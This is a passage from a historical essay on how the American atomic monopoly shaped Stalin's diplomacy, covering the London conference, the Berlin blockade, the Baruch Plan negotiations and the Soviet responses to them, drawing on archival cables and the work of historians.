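Three days before Novikov's telegram, Soviet newspapers printed Stalin's replies to Alexander Werth, the Moscow correspondent of the Sunday Times (Durbrow, 1946, *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Durbrow) to the Secretary of State*). Werth had asked whether there was a real danger of a new war and whether the American monopoly threatened peace. Stalin replied that he saw no real danger of war at present, and that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with "weak nerves" and could not decide a war (Stalin, 1946, *Answers to the Questions Posed by A. Werth*). He admitted that the monopoly was a threat, but said that it could not last long and that the world would ban the use of the bomb. A month later Molotov cabled Stalin about a plan to propose such a ban at the United Nations (Molotov, 1946).

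Stalin's public answers about the danger of war agree quite closely with the private papers. He told Werth that people were raising the alarm to scare naive politicians into concessions, and Novikov reported the same in secret. Stalin probably believed this part of the interview, though historians might reasonably dismiss it as propaganda if it were the only evidence.

Stalin was much less frank about the bomb itself. He said it was not enough to decide a war, but he was devoting scarce money, scientists and prison labour to building one. In front of foreign guests at a Kremlin reception in December 1945, Molotov joked that James Conant, the American science adviser, might have an atomic bomb in his waistcoat pocket. Stalin cut him short, said the bomb was too serious to joke about, and praised the scientists who had made it. His later show of indifference fitted the policy of tenacity, because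 a threat is of little use in negotiations if the other side does not appear frightened.

Stalin's public and private statements about the West differed even more. He told Werth that he absolutely believed in long and friendly cooperation with the Western democracies, and he would not confirm that Britain and America wanted to encircle the Soviet Union. Yet in November 1945 he had told his colleagues that Churchill and the Labour government were organising a bloc with the United States and France against the Soviet Union.

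In October 1946, the American embassy reported in a telegram published by the State Department (1946) that the Soviet press had covered the Werth interview fully while continuing to print warnings about capitalist encirclement and a coming war. An American trying to judge Soviet intentions from this coverage had much the same difficulty as Stalin had in judging Truman's.

Soviet leaders also left it unclear how far their own project had got. Stalin told Baillie plainly in 1946 that the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb, but Molotov later announced, before the country had tested one, that the bomb had "long since ceased to be a secret". Time's *Atomic Age* describes party officials in the Bolshoi Theatre beaming at each other with relief, and American editors running the remark under huge headlines. It also points out that American scientists had been saying the same for two years.

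### Why a small stockpile did not reassure Moscow

Carnegie Quarterly reports that, thanks to Fuchs, Stalin knew how many bombs the Americans had from 1946 to 1948. Even the highest total, given as fifty-six for 1948, was far too small to seriously threaten so large a country, so he might have been expected to relax.

The exact numbers are somewhat doubtful. Fuchs had moved to Britain well before 1948 and could no longer count American bombs. Fifty-six is also the official American count for 1948 without the retired bombs subtracted, which suggests that the figures come from American records. Fuchs could more easily have told Moscow that the stockpile was small and roughly how fast it might grow, which would still have been more than Truman told some of his own war planners.

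Knowing the number of American bombs probably did help Stalin stay calm about an immediate attack, but it was much less use against political pressure. Two bombs had destroyed two cities, and a government in Eastern Europe or a nervous Soviet minister could be intimidated without believing there were a hundred more. Stalin's tough line began in September 1945, when the Americans had hardly any bombs.

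The American stockpile was also bound to grow. A spy who reported the total for 1946 could tell Stalin little about the total in 1949, and nothing about its size in the war he expected in the 1960s. He had to assume that by then the Soviet Union would either have its own bomb or face an enemy with thousands of them. He therefore still had reason to build a bomb, and the small stockpile gave him time to do it.

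The Soviet leaders also found it hard to believe good news from their own people. In 1941 a spy in London sent Moscow a British report showing that a bomb was feasible. Beria suspected a trap, partly because his British agents' information seemed too good. Years later, when the physicist Anatoly Alexandrov showed him some plutonium, Beria asked how he could be sure what it was. Alexandrov told him to feel its warmth, and Beria replied that someone could have heated it up. After the 1949 Soviet test, he asked a physicist who had watched the American explosions at Bikini whether this one had looked the same. He is unlikely to have relied on one spy's estimate of American production for the country's safety.

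Holloway's simpler explanation is that Stalin saw more danger in the American monopoly than in the bomb itself, and the obvious way to end the monopoly was to build a Soviet bomb. Even if Truman had renounced any diplomatic use of the American bomb, it would still have existed, and Stalin and Molotov would still have counted it in the balance of power.

### What the archives leave out

Historians know as much as they do about Stalin's thinking in late 1945 largely because he was on holiday and communicated with Molotov by cable. Pechatnov points out that when both men were in Moscow, they settled matters by talking, and nobody wrote the conversations down. The surviving cables therefore cluster in periods when one of them was away, and they deal with whatever Molotov was negotiating at the time. They would be unlikely to discuss the bomb, which Beria handled in Moscow under extreme secrecy.

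When Holloway described his sources for the Cold War International History Project (1994), the most important collections from Stalin's time were still closed. He had to rely heavily on memoirs, which were vague about dates and tended to overstate the writer's own role. Censorship had left other gaps, and a 1988 volume of recollections about Kurchatov never mentioned Beria, who had run the whole project. The Russian government has since released a great deal more, and Holloway said in 2018 that the new material would change some details of his account but not the main story.

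Witnesses disagree about how Stalin reacted when Truman told him about the new weapon at Potsdam. Truman wrote in his memoirs that Stalin said he hoped Truman would use it against Japan. The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, was standing nearby and heard only a thank-you. Stalin's interpreter said that he just nodded. Three Soviet participants, Molotov, Gromyko and Marshal Georgy Zhukov, remembered him saying afterwards that the Soviet project must speed up. He may well have said it, but he did not sign the decree until two weeks after Hiroshima, and the three men were writing much later, when they knew the outcome.

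Gordin devotes about two-thirds of his history of the monopoly to the American side and one-third to the Soviet, because the Americans, who had the weapon, produced most of the documents. He does not think anyone could change that balance. Confident statements about Stalin's motives, in either direction, therefore usually rest on a few cables and a good deal of interpretation.

### Was it the bomb, ideology or Stalin himself?

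Holloway thinks the bomb had an important but limited effect. It made Stalin more cautious about war but more stubborn in negotiations, because any compromise might look like a surrender to atomic threats. Holloway thinks relations would have been bad anyway, and the bomb made them worse. When he began his book, he agreed with Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had wanted the Allies to approach Moscow early about the bomb as a common danger. By the end, he doubted that Stalin could have seen it that way.

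Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko give the bomb a larger role in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008). They argue that it pushed two wary allies into confrontation, because only complete cooperation could have made either safe from it, and neither was capable of that. Vladislav Zubok's *A Failed Empire* (2007) starts with what Stalin already wanted. It describes a "revolutionary-imperial paradigm", a mixture of communist mission and traditional great-power ambition, that shaped Soviet policy before and after Hiroshima.

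The cables support Zubok's account of the quarrels. Soviet diplomats began planning a claim to one of Italy's African colonies in 1944 and raised it with the Americans in June 1945, before the first atomic test. Stalin's determination to control Romania and Bulgaria was not a response to Hiroshima either.

The crash programme is harder to explain this way. In 1943 Stalin was just as Leninist and just as suspicious, and he had good intelligence about the Manhattan Project, yet he left Kurchatov with a small laboratory. The war against Germany explains much of the delay, but in May 1945, with Germany beaten, Kurchatov and Beria were still asking for only a modest expansion. The change came in August, after the Americans had shown that the bomb worked and that they would use it.

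Stalin's character also mattered, as a comparison with Molotov suggests. Molotov was as committed a communist as Stalin and had no fondness for the West, but he was inclined to take up Byrnes's treaty on Germany, trade concessions and be polite to journalists until Stalin frightened him out of it. With Molotov in charge, the Soviet Union might have struck more bargains with the Americans in 1945. It is much harder to argue that he, or any other Soviet leader, would have decided after Hiroshima to do without a bomb.

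## Did the United States win concessions with the bomb?

During its monopoly, the United States won almost no concessions from the Soviet Union by demanding them. It did better at keeping the Soviet Union from making gains, though the bomb was only one possible reason. Political scientists call making a rival give up something it has or stop something it is doing compellence, and keeping a rival from acting at all deterrence.

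A few events in August 1945 suggested that the bomb might help compel Soviet concessions. On 16 August Stalin asked Truman for an occupation zone in northern Japan and wrote that a refusal would gravely offend Russian public opinion. Truman refused. On 27 August the Soviet military command forbade its forces to send any ship or plane towards Hokkaido, according to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter on the Berlin crisis by the political scientist Paul Avey. At about the same time, the Soviet authorities in Bulgaria let the government postpone an election that the Americans and British had protested against.

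Both retreats came within three weeks of Hiroshima, but Stalin gave up little in either. The Soviet army did not control Hokkaido, and it still occupied Bulgaria after the postponement.

### London, September 1945

The Council of Foreign Ministers met in London on 11 September to begin drafting peace treaties with Germany's former allies. Stimson wrote in his diary that Byrnes was going with "the implied threat of the bomb in his pocket", according to a Department of Energy history. Byrnes seems to have expected the bomb to influence the talks without his mentioning it. Holloway, quoted in Carnegie Quarterly, found that Washington had no clear strategy for using the bomb to win concessions.

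Byrnes most wanted changes in Romania and Bulgaria. He and Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, would not discuss peace treaties with either country until its pro-Soviet government took in other parties. Stalin cabled Molotov on 12 September to stand firm on Romania, and told him the next day not to be afraid if the session broke up without major decisions. Molotov wanted a Soviet trusteeship over Tripolitania, in what is now Libya, and an Allied council with real power over occupied Japan, but Byrnes and Bevin gave him neither.

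Molotov also made fun of the bomb. At one tense moment he asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket.

The meeting finally broke down over who could take part in discussing the treaties. On the first day Molotov had agreed that France and China could join in discussing all of them, though without a vote on most. Stalin preferred to deal with the Americans and British alone, and on 21 September he sent Molotov a furious reprimand. Pechatnov notes that it used the formal Russian word for "you" instead of the comradely one. The next day Molotov told his astonished colleagues that they must correct "the mistake of September 11" or he would stop discussing the treaties. Truman and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, appealed to Stalin over Molotov's head. Stalin pretended to have asked Molotov for an explanation and found it convincing.

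After several days of deadlock, Byrnes offered to accept the Soviet procedure if the Soviet side agreed to a larger peace conference later. Stalin told Molotov to show "complete adamancy", even if the Americans made concessions in the hope of getting some in return. He thought a failed conference would be a failure for Byrnes and nothing for Moscow to regret. Molotov was a little more flexible and suggested making a deal if the Americans gave way on either Japan or the Balkans. The Americans gave way on neither, and on 2 October the ministers went home without an agreement.

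It is hard to tell how much the bomb contributed to Stalin's toughness. His instructions to Molotov dealt with Romania, Japan and procedure, and he might well have refused the same demands if America had had no atomic weapons. London is therefore better evidence that the bomb failed to soften him than that it hardened him. Craig and Radchenko, however, believe it did harden him. They argue that Stalin's policy and Molotov's language both became harsher soon after Hiroshima, according to Times Higher Education's review of *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*.

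Byrnes came home disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon, but he was no keener to negotiate about it. On 10 October he told Forrestal, then Secretary of the Navy, and Robert Patterson, Stimson's successor, that he would urge Truman to put off talks on international control. American minutes of that month, published by the State Department, record him agreeing with General Groves that the United States did not yet know enough about atomic energy to discuss international cooperation. He later described the London meeting as a test of strength that had taught the Soviet leaders they could not force the Americans to accept the Soviet position, and Stalin had concluded much the same about the Americans' ability to force him.

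Stalin showed his displeasure by recalling his representative from Japan and cancelling a visit to the United States by Marshal Zhukov. But he did not want a complete break, and a few weeks later he accepted Truman's proposal that both armies leave Czechoslovakia at the same time. He expected the Western governments to make the first move towards a settlement. Byrnes did so by arranging the December meeting in Moscow, which left out France and China as Stalin had wanted.

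### The Berlin blockade

Stalin's decision to blockade Berlin in June 1948 is puzzling if the monopoly was supposed to deter him. He could have waited for his own bomb, which was little more than a year away. Avey argues that Stalin thought he would lose Germany if he waited. The Americans, British and French were about to form a West German state from their occupation zones, and on 18 June they told the Soviet authorities that they were introducing a new currency there. Just before the blockade, Molotov said that if the Soviet Union lost in Germany, it would have lost the last war.

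Stalin hoped to make the Western governments either renegotiate Germany's future or leave Berlin, and he proceeded carefully. Soviet officials had been interfering with trains to the city since March, which let them see how the Americans would react. They closed the roads on 19 June and the railways and waterways five days later. Berlin lay deep inside the Soviet zone, so they could do this without entering Western territory, and any attempt to break through by land would have to come from the Western powers.

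The Soviets also left the air routes open. Sebastian Cox, writing in the RAF's *Air Power Review*, says that they expected the airlift to fail to supply a city of 2.5 million people. But they did surprisingly little to obstruct it. They could have jammed the radar that guided the transport planes but did not, and they kept working with Western officers at the city's air traffic centre. They did not completely seal off West Berlin either. In October 1948 American intelligence officers reported that trade with the Soviet side still met most of West Berlin's needs. Soviet forces in Germany had no orders to prepare an attack.

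Some sixty American B-29 bombers landed at three British air bases on 17 and 18 July, in the fourth week of the blockade, according to *History of Bombers in Europe*, an account by the American military command in Europe (EUCOM). Although these planes could not carry atomic bombs, Truman meant them to suggest that he would defend Western Europe with atomic weapons if he had to. He probably would have. In September he approved a policy paper saying that the country must be ready to use atomic weapons, and he told Forrestal that he prayed he would never have to make the decision but would make it if necessary.

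American officials believed that this mixture of restraint and resolve had worked. They extended the bombers' thirty-day stay to sixty days, then ninety, and eventually agreed with the British to keep American forces in Britain indefinitely. When the Korean War began in 1950, Truman sent B-29s to Britain again. Holloway points out that these planes could carry atomic bombs, although they again came without any, and that Truman sent them partly to signal resolve, as he had over Berlin.

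Soviet leaders seem to have concluded very little from the bombers. They probably knew that the planes could not carry atomic weapons, and they already assumed that the United States would use the bomb in a war. On 30 June, more than two weeks before the B-29s landed, the Politburo had approved new anti-aircraft forces, mainly to protect Moscow. Avey finds no change in Soviet conduct after the bombers arrived. He admits that there is little direct evidence of Stalin weighing an American atomic attack in his decisions about Berlin. His case rests on what Soviet leaders said about the bomb at other times and on how well their behaviour fits his argument.

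Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 in return for another meeting of foreign ministers. At that meeting the Soviet side accepted an obligation to keep the routes to Berlin working, which gave the Western powers a firmer right of access than before. Stalin had also failed to prevent a West German state. The United States had clearly won, but it did so by flying food and coal into the city.

The bomb may still have helped by deterring Stalin from shooting down the planes, but he had other reasons to hold back. His country was exhausted, the United States could out-produce it in a long war, and for the first few months he thought waiting favored him.

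### Did Truman bomb Japan to impress Moscow?

If Truman destroyed Hiroshima partly to intimidate Stalin, atomic diplomacy began before Byrnes set out for London. The historian Gar Alperovitz made the best-known version of this claim in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965). According to Gill's summary in *Cold War Origins*, Alperovitz argued that the United States needed the bombs to obtain a surrender on its own terms before the Soviet Union could invade and claim a say in the region, not to defeat Japan or save American lives. In this account, American diplomacy in Europe then became firmer, and Moscow became more willing to yield, but only until the London meeting.

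Some of what happened at Potsdam supports Alperovitz. Stimson's diary for 22 July, quoted in the State Department's *Editor's Note* on the conversation, records Churchill saying that Truman had seemed "much fortified" the day before and had stood up to the Russians emphatically. Churchill had just read the report on the Trinity test and now understood why. In a note that the State Department also reprints, Churchill wrote that the United States clearly no longer wanted the Soviet Union in the war against Japan. Byrnes confirmed this in a 1965 press report held by Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, saying that neither he nor Truman had been anxious for Soviet entry once they knew the test had succeeded.

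This evidence shows that the bomb changed what American leaders wanted from Stalin, but not that they would have spared Hiroshima if Stalin had not been a concern. They could have wanted Japan to surrender quickly both to save American soldiers and to keep Soviet ones out. Holloway's view that Truman mainly wanted a surrender comes from Barton Bernstein, another American historian, who treats the effect on Moscow as a secondary benefit that confirmed the decision. Bernstein's account fits the evidence better than Alperovitz's thesis because it explains the remarks at Potsdam without making them the reason for the bombing.

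Stalin's reaction would probably have been the same in either case. According to one account that Avey quotes, Stalin told Beria that Truman was trying to exert pressure and dominate, right after Truman mentioned the new weapon at Potsdam. If he did, he had made up his mind almost two weeks before Hiroshima, so he could hardly have been judging Truman's reasons for bombing it. Molotov saw the bombs similarly, saying many years later that the Americans had aimed them at the Soviet Union rather than Japan.

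With proof that Bernstein was right, Stalin would have known something about Truman's thinking in July, but not how Byrnes, who hoped to benefit from the bomb, would use it in September.

### Why the bomb made Stalin both careful and stubborn

The two effects Holloway found, more caution about war and more stubbornness in negotiations, are consistent with each other because both follow from being the weaker party.

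Suppose the man with the guard dog, from the earlier example, asks the family next door to move their shed. The request is small, and they might have agreed if he had no dog. But he is standing at the fence with the dog beside him. If they move the shed, he may conclude that they agreed because of the dog and come back about the hedge, then the parking space. He may have no such plan today, but he cannot prove that he never will. The family therefore have to consider all the requests that might follow, and they have good reason to quarrel over the shed if moving it could eventually lose them half the garden.

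If Stalin changed Romania's government at Byrnes's request, the Americans might conclude that the bomb had made him give in, and ask for changes in Bulgaria or Poland. Refusing was fairly safe, because Truman was not going to go to war over Romania's government. This helps to explain why Stalin's policy of standing firm extended even to the seating of France and China, and why Molotov joked about the bomb.

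The same fear of further demands could make Stalin refuse even a fair proposal. If he accepted one while the Americans had the bomb, they might think the bomb had made him give in. He would have worried about this even if he had believed Byrnes meant well.

Stalin could refuse American requests at a conference for years, but he had much more reason to be careful about anything that might start a war. Gromyko later recalled that the General Staff had worried about what ten or fifteen atomic bombs could do to the main Soviet cities, and in 1950 Stalin said that even a few could destroy Moscow. He nevertheless thought in 1949 that the United States was less ready to attack than the Soviet Union was to repel it. But if fighting over Berlin had turned into a general war, he could have expected the United States to use atomic bombs, so he did not want his pilots to fire on an American plane.

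Stalin's other retreats in these years fit this pattern. In 1946 he withdrew his troops from Iran after the Iranians appealed to the United States and the United Nations. This was perhaps the closest the United States came to a successful demand, but the Soviet Union had already promised to leave by March. The same year, he dropped his demand for control of the Turkish Straits when Turkey refused with Western backing. In either case, no one can separate the effect of the bomb from his general wish to avoid a war so soon after the last one.

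Holloway thinks that Stalin, by refusing to look intimidated, ended cooperation with the West sooner than he had foreseen. His stubbornness helped persuade Western governments that the Soviet Union was aggressive, and they responded by forming NATO and rearming.

### What the statistical studies add

Political scientists have since tested whether nuclear weapons generally help states get their way. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001 to make another state change its behaviour or give something up, and found that states with nuclear weapons were no more likely to succeed than states without them. The historian Francis Gavin, in *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019), quotes their verdict that atomic bombs have given states "precious little coercive leverage". Matthew Kroenig, by contrast, studied crises between nuclear-armed states and found that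 the side with more warheads was more likely to achieve its basic goals.

Sechser and Fuhrmann disagree with Kroenig partly because they counted different outcomes as success. They looked only at compellence, while in Kroenig's study a state could also win a crisis by defending what it already had. Defending is generally easier, and is roughly what the United States did in Berlin. The studies also covered different opponents. Many of the states threatened in Sechser and Fuhrmann's cases had no nuclear weapons, just as the Soviet Union had none before 1949. Kroenig included only crises in which both sides had them, so his results exclude the entire American monopoly.

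Both studies also leave out demands that a weaker state met quietly before anyone made a threat, so they would have missed any concessions the bomb won that way. In London, though, Byrnes hoped the bomb would help him without an open threat, and Stalin refused him.

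## What did the Baruch Plan offer, and why did the Soviet Union refuse it?

The United States had won almost nothing at conferences by leaving the threat of the bomb unspoken, and in 1946 it offered to give the bomb up. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreigners and hand over its own secret programme to an international authority while the Americans still had bombs. Stalin was unlikely to accept that. He would probably have refused better terms too, but the Americans never offered any, so nobody can be sure.

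### Why the plan's authors distrusted inspection

Most of Baruch's plan came from a committee chaired by Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, which Byrnes had set up after the Moscow conference. The committee, which included Groves, Bush and Conant, left the detailed work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government corporation that built dams and power stations. One of the consultants, Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos, supplied their central idea. The committee sent the result, now known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, to Byrnes on 17 March 1946.

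The simplest form of control would have let every country develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes if it promised not to make bombs, with inspectors to check. The consultants thought this would fail. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study written for Congress, explains that their objection began with the fact that producing atomic power and making a bomb require much of the same work. Both require mining and refining uranium, and both may use the same kind of reactor, which produces plutonium whatever its owner intends. Inspectors could see what the reactor was doing, but they would have to guess what the plutonium was for. To be sure that none of it was diverted, they would have to watch every step from the mine onwards.

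This would take a great many highly skilled inspectors, because atomic science was changing quickly and a government might exploit a discovery that the inspectors had not heard of. But the consultants doubted that first-rate scientists would want to spend their careers as policemen. They also expected large numbers of foreign inspectors to cause friction, and thought it would be "as obnoxious to Americans as to any others".

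The consultants worried most about the effects of suspicion. If each country ran its own atomic industry, each would wonder whether the others were cheating, and that fear would give it a reason to start a secret programme. A treaty that relied on inspection alone might therefore create the rivalry it was supposed to prevent.

### What the international authority would own

The consultants proposed that no country do the dangerous work. A new Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, and build and operate the plants that separated uranium for bombs and the reactors that made plutonium. A government that did any of this itself would be breaking the rules, whatever its purpose, so an inspector who found a uranium mine that did not belong to the authority would not need to determine what the uranium was for.

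The authority would do its own research, including on weapons, so that it would learn of new dangers before anyone could exploit them. The consultants hoped the research would also attract able scientists who would not want to work for a body that only carried out inspections.

Individual countries could keep the work that the consultants considered safe, such as research reactors and power stations. The authority would supply them with "denatured" fuel, adulterated so that it would produce power but would not readily explode. The consultants mistakenly believed that purifying it again would take a large effort that others could easily notice. Wu observes that, twenty-five years later, nobody had shown that denaturing worked in practice, and Zaidi and Dafoe state that it is not technically possible. Baruch already doubted it in June 1946. Without denaturing, the authority would have had to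 watch national power stations much more closely than its designers intended.

A country could also seize the authority's plants on its own territory. One of the report's drafters imagined a ruler of "Ruritania" who expels the international staff and sets his own scientists to work. He would need about a year to produce a bomb, and in that time other countries would go to war with him with conventional weapons, starting with an air raid on the plant. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would have them all if the scheme collapsed. This was perhaps the plan's most attractive feature for Moscow, since all the working plants in 1946 were in the United States.

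The authority could therefore warn that a country was making a bomb, but could not physically stop it. Acheson, Conant and Lilienthal accepted this and did not think complete security was possible.

The consultants were less convincing about secret plants. They argued that no country could hide the whole effort from mine to bomb because it was so vast. The Soviet project became enormous, yet American intelligence still misjudged its progress. The argument holds only if the authority's staff can travel freely, and whether they could do so in the Soviet Union was in dispute.

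### What Baruch changed

Baruch was annoyed that the government had published the report before he could present a plan, because he did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. He brought in his own advisers, most of them businessmen who knew little about atomic energy. Acheson's committee and the consultants declined to continue under him, partly because they wanted to be free to disagree with him in public.

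Some of Baruch's changes protected private business. Mining executives told him that an international body could not manage mines worldwide, and Fred Searls, the mining engineer on his team, had similar doubts. Baruch therefore gave the authority "dominion" over uranium and thorium. He kept the word deliberately loose so that companies and governments could keep mining under the authority's control.

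Baruch's most important change was to add penalties. The consultants had left them out because, in the Department of Energy's account, they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch thought that a plan without penalties would give the American public a false sense of safety. On 14 June he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that countries that broke the agreement must face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and that no member of the Security Council should be able to veto it. He feared that there might be only three months' warning, too little for a long debate. The American list of offences included possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants, and wilfully interfering with its work.

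Several Americans, including Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann, thought the veto was the wrong thing to fight about. If a great power started making bombs, the only punishment likely to stop it was war, and the other countries could go to war without the Security Council's permission. The United States had also wanted a veto when it helped write the UN Charter in 1945, because its officials knew that Congress would not let an untried organisation send American troops into battle without American consent.

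These critics were right that the veto could not have protected the Soviet Union from an attack, but it mattered more to Moscow than they acknowledged. Without it, if Soviet officials turned inspectors away from a factory, a majority of the Security Council might decide that this was wilful interference and authorise punishment, including war. Most UN members leaned towards the United States, so the Soviet Union could expect to lose the vote. The veto at least ensured that any attack on the Soviet Union would lack the UN's approval.

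Baruch would not compromise on the veto. Byrnes had refused to let him propose abolishing all weapons, and Wu suggests that Baruch made up for this disappointment by seeking the tightest control he could get over atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe add that Baruch had told the American public so often how important the veto was that he had left himself little room to retreat.

### Gromyko's reverse order

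Gromyko replied on 19 June by proposing a treaty to ban the production and use of atomic weapons. Countries that had bombs would destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each country would pass its own laws to punish offenders. Two committees would meanwhile work out how to share scientific information and ensure compliance, and the veto would remain in place. The historian Joseph Nogee, whom Wu quotes, thought this was a few principles and a proposal to hold more meetings rather than a plan.

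Gromyko's treaty would have required the United States to break up its few bombs within months, with no means of checking whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The United States would have kept the factories and the people who knew how to make more, but it would have given up its existing bombs in exchange for a Soviet promise. The Soviet Union acknowledged that the second agreement, on controls, might never follow.

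Historians generally think that Moscow did not expect the Americans to accept its proposal to ban the bomb, and made it mainly for propaganda. It was good propaganda because a ban is much easier to understand than an Atomic Development Authority.

### Who would have to go first

Baruch and Gromyko both proposed eliminating atomic bombs and establishing some form of international control. They disagreed about which should come first, and the order determined which country would be in danger during the transition.

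Lilienthal's consultants had not wanted to discuss the order of the plan's stages, because they thought a timetable would write distrust into the plan and make it look like an American product. Acheson's committee insisted. Bush pointed out that the United States had sent its army home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its army. If the Americans gave up their monopoly in one step, the Soviet Union would be the stronger military power. Groves wanted to know exactly where Americans would stand at each point "if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". Acheson saw the stages as a test, in which the United States would stop if the first one revealed bad faith. The consultants reluctantly added a general section on the subject.

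Neither they nor Baruch ever produced a full timetable. The table below follows the sequence that their proposals imply.

| Stage | What Moscow has revealed | What Washington has given up | What the US holds if Moscow quits | What the USSR holds if Washington quits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty agreed | Nothing | Some scientific theory | All its bombs and plants | A secret programme |
| Survey and control of uranium | Its ore deposits, and probably much about its progress | Little more, and it may still be making bombs | Bombs, plants and knowledge of Soviet sites | A programme that is no longer secret |
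| Authority takes over the plants | Its laboratories and factories | Control of its plants and its practical knowledge | Bombs, and the plants on its soil | Some American knowledge, and any plants on its soil |
| Bombs dismantled | Whatever inspectors ask to see | The bombs | Experience, and the plants on its soil | Any plants on its soil, and a larger army |

The plan was to be carried out in stages, and the United States could have walked out at any time before the last one and kept its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. It would have let the United States block its own disarmament even as Baruch asked the Soviet Union to give up its veto over punishment for violations.

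Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, made much the same complaint to Truman in July 1946. He argued that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play in the negotiations: the Americans did not know how far its scientists had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. The American hand was far stronger, with bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases covering half the globe. Yet the United States was asking Moscow to show both its cards immediately, and would then decide whether to keep playing. When Wallace's criticisms became public in September, Baruch complained that they were undermining him, and Truman asked Wallace to leave the Cabinet.

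Wallace described the early stages accurately but paid less attention to the last one. After revealing its secrets, the Soviet Union would still have had its army in the middle of Europe, and once the bombs were gone, the United States would have had nothing comparable there. American officials feared the last stage for much the same reason that Soviet officials feared the early ones. In July, Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States must not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm against it.

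This helps to explain why the American delegation was so vague about the last stage. It would not say when the United States would stop making bombs, only that the country would give them up once the controls then in operation clearly made every country secure. The UN Atomic Energy Commission, where ten of the twelve members supported the American plan, would decide when a stage was complete. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a historian of the talks whom Wu cites, wrote that by January 1947 the American army had shrunk so far that Soviet acceptance would have left the United States "naked".

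Acheson had told his colleagues that on the day the United States agreed to the plan, it would only promise to give everything away later. The Soviet Union would have had to rely on that promise, perhaps for years and through a change of president, after giving up the secrecy that protected its own programme.

### From the first rejection to the vote

In July Gromyko told the Commission that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". He said that inspection on the scale Baruch wanted was incompatible with national sovereignty, and that countries would have to rely on cooperation within the United Nations.

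With the politicians deadlocked, the Commission asked its scientists whether effective control was possible. On 2 October they reported that they could find no scientific reason to think it was impossible. The Soviet representative called their conclusions "hypothetical and conditional" because they rested on incomplete information, most of it from the Americans. Wu thinks the negotiators relied too heavily on technical reports like this one. The scientists could identify which parts of an atomic industry needed watching, but they could not give Stalin a reason to let Americans watch them.

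Molotov arrived in New York later that month sounding friendly, and American officials expected him not to criticize the plan harshly. On 29 October he attacked it in the General Assembly as a device for keeping the American monopoly, and insulted Baruch. He warned that the other side might one day answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else". He also proposed a general reduction of armaments, a subject Byrnes had forbidden Baruch to raise.

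The Soviet delegation could be flexible when a text committed nobody to much. On 14 December a committee of the General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution on arms reduction that had begun as an American draft. Molotov and Stalin had approved the draft as a basis, and the final version included most of Molotov's changes. The resolution urged the Security Council to speed up its work on keeping atomic weapons out of national armed forces, but it did not settle who would inspect whom.

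Baruch meanwhile pressed for a vote on his own plan. On 5 December he put forward the proposals he wanted in the Commission's report to the Security Council, and at the end of the month the Commission approved the report by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, so it did not need to vote against it in the Commission. Baruch and his team then resigned.

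The talks went on without him, largely because public opinion and America's allies would not let the delegates stop. In 1947 the Soviet delegation proposed twelve amendments to the Commission's report. One would have let the control body decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". The wording was vague, but it moved the argument away from the Security Council's veto and towards the powers of the control body, where Bechhoefer thought a compromise would have been easier. The Commission did not accept the amendments, and in May 1948 it reported a stalemate. The General Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949, two months after Truman announced the Soviet test.

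### What Soviet officials said in private

On 12 October 1946, Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and Beria that their side was conducting a "passive defense" and that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose any kind of checking. David Holloway describes the letter and the cables that followed it in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Skobeltsyn also disliked the American plan. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he expected that any international body in charge of atomic energy would in practice be American.

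The Soviet line changed soon afterwards. In his interview with Baillie on 28 October, Stalin said that strict international control was necessary, and Holloway assumes he was responding to Skobeltsyn's advice. On 7 November Molotov cabled Stalin from New York that the Americans were criticising the Soviet proposals for leaving out international control. He suggested adding a call for permanent control through the Security Council, with special bodies to carry out inspections. Stalin agreed two days later. His only comment was that inspectors for ordinary arms reductions should be separate from those for atomic energy, because the first job would be temporary and the second permanent.

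In private exchanges with his foreign minister, Molotov, Stalin approved inspection and even called it permanent. He could have told Molotov to use the idea only as a slogan, but he did not. A reader might see this as evidence of a missed opportunity.

But Molotov had presented inspection to Stalin as a way to answer American criticism. In the cables, as Holloway describes them, they do not discuss what the inspectors would see, whether they could look for undeclared plants, or whether the Soviet bomb project would stop. The new bodies would also work within the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Holloway concludes that Stalin and Molotov paid careful attention to how their position looked, which does not mean they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

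The Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev was franker in October 1946. He told Franklin Lindsay, one of Baruch's aides, that his government was not interested in the American proposals and wanted to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside". The Department of Energy's historians describe this as one of the few private exchanges on record. It is one diplomat's remark, written down by an American, but it fits Stalin's actions at the time better than the public speeches do.

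Two years later, the Soviet Union still wanted prohibition to come first. In November 1948, Moscow drafted instructions for its delegation on a proposal to give each country a quota of atomic production. According to a summary in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of the Soviet papers, the delegates were to say that quotas were useless unless the world first prohibited atomic weapons.

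### Why thorough inspection looked dangerous

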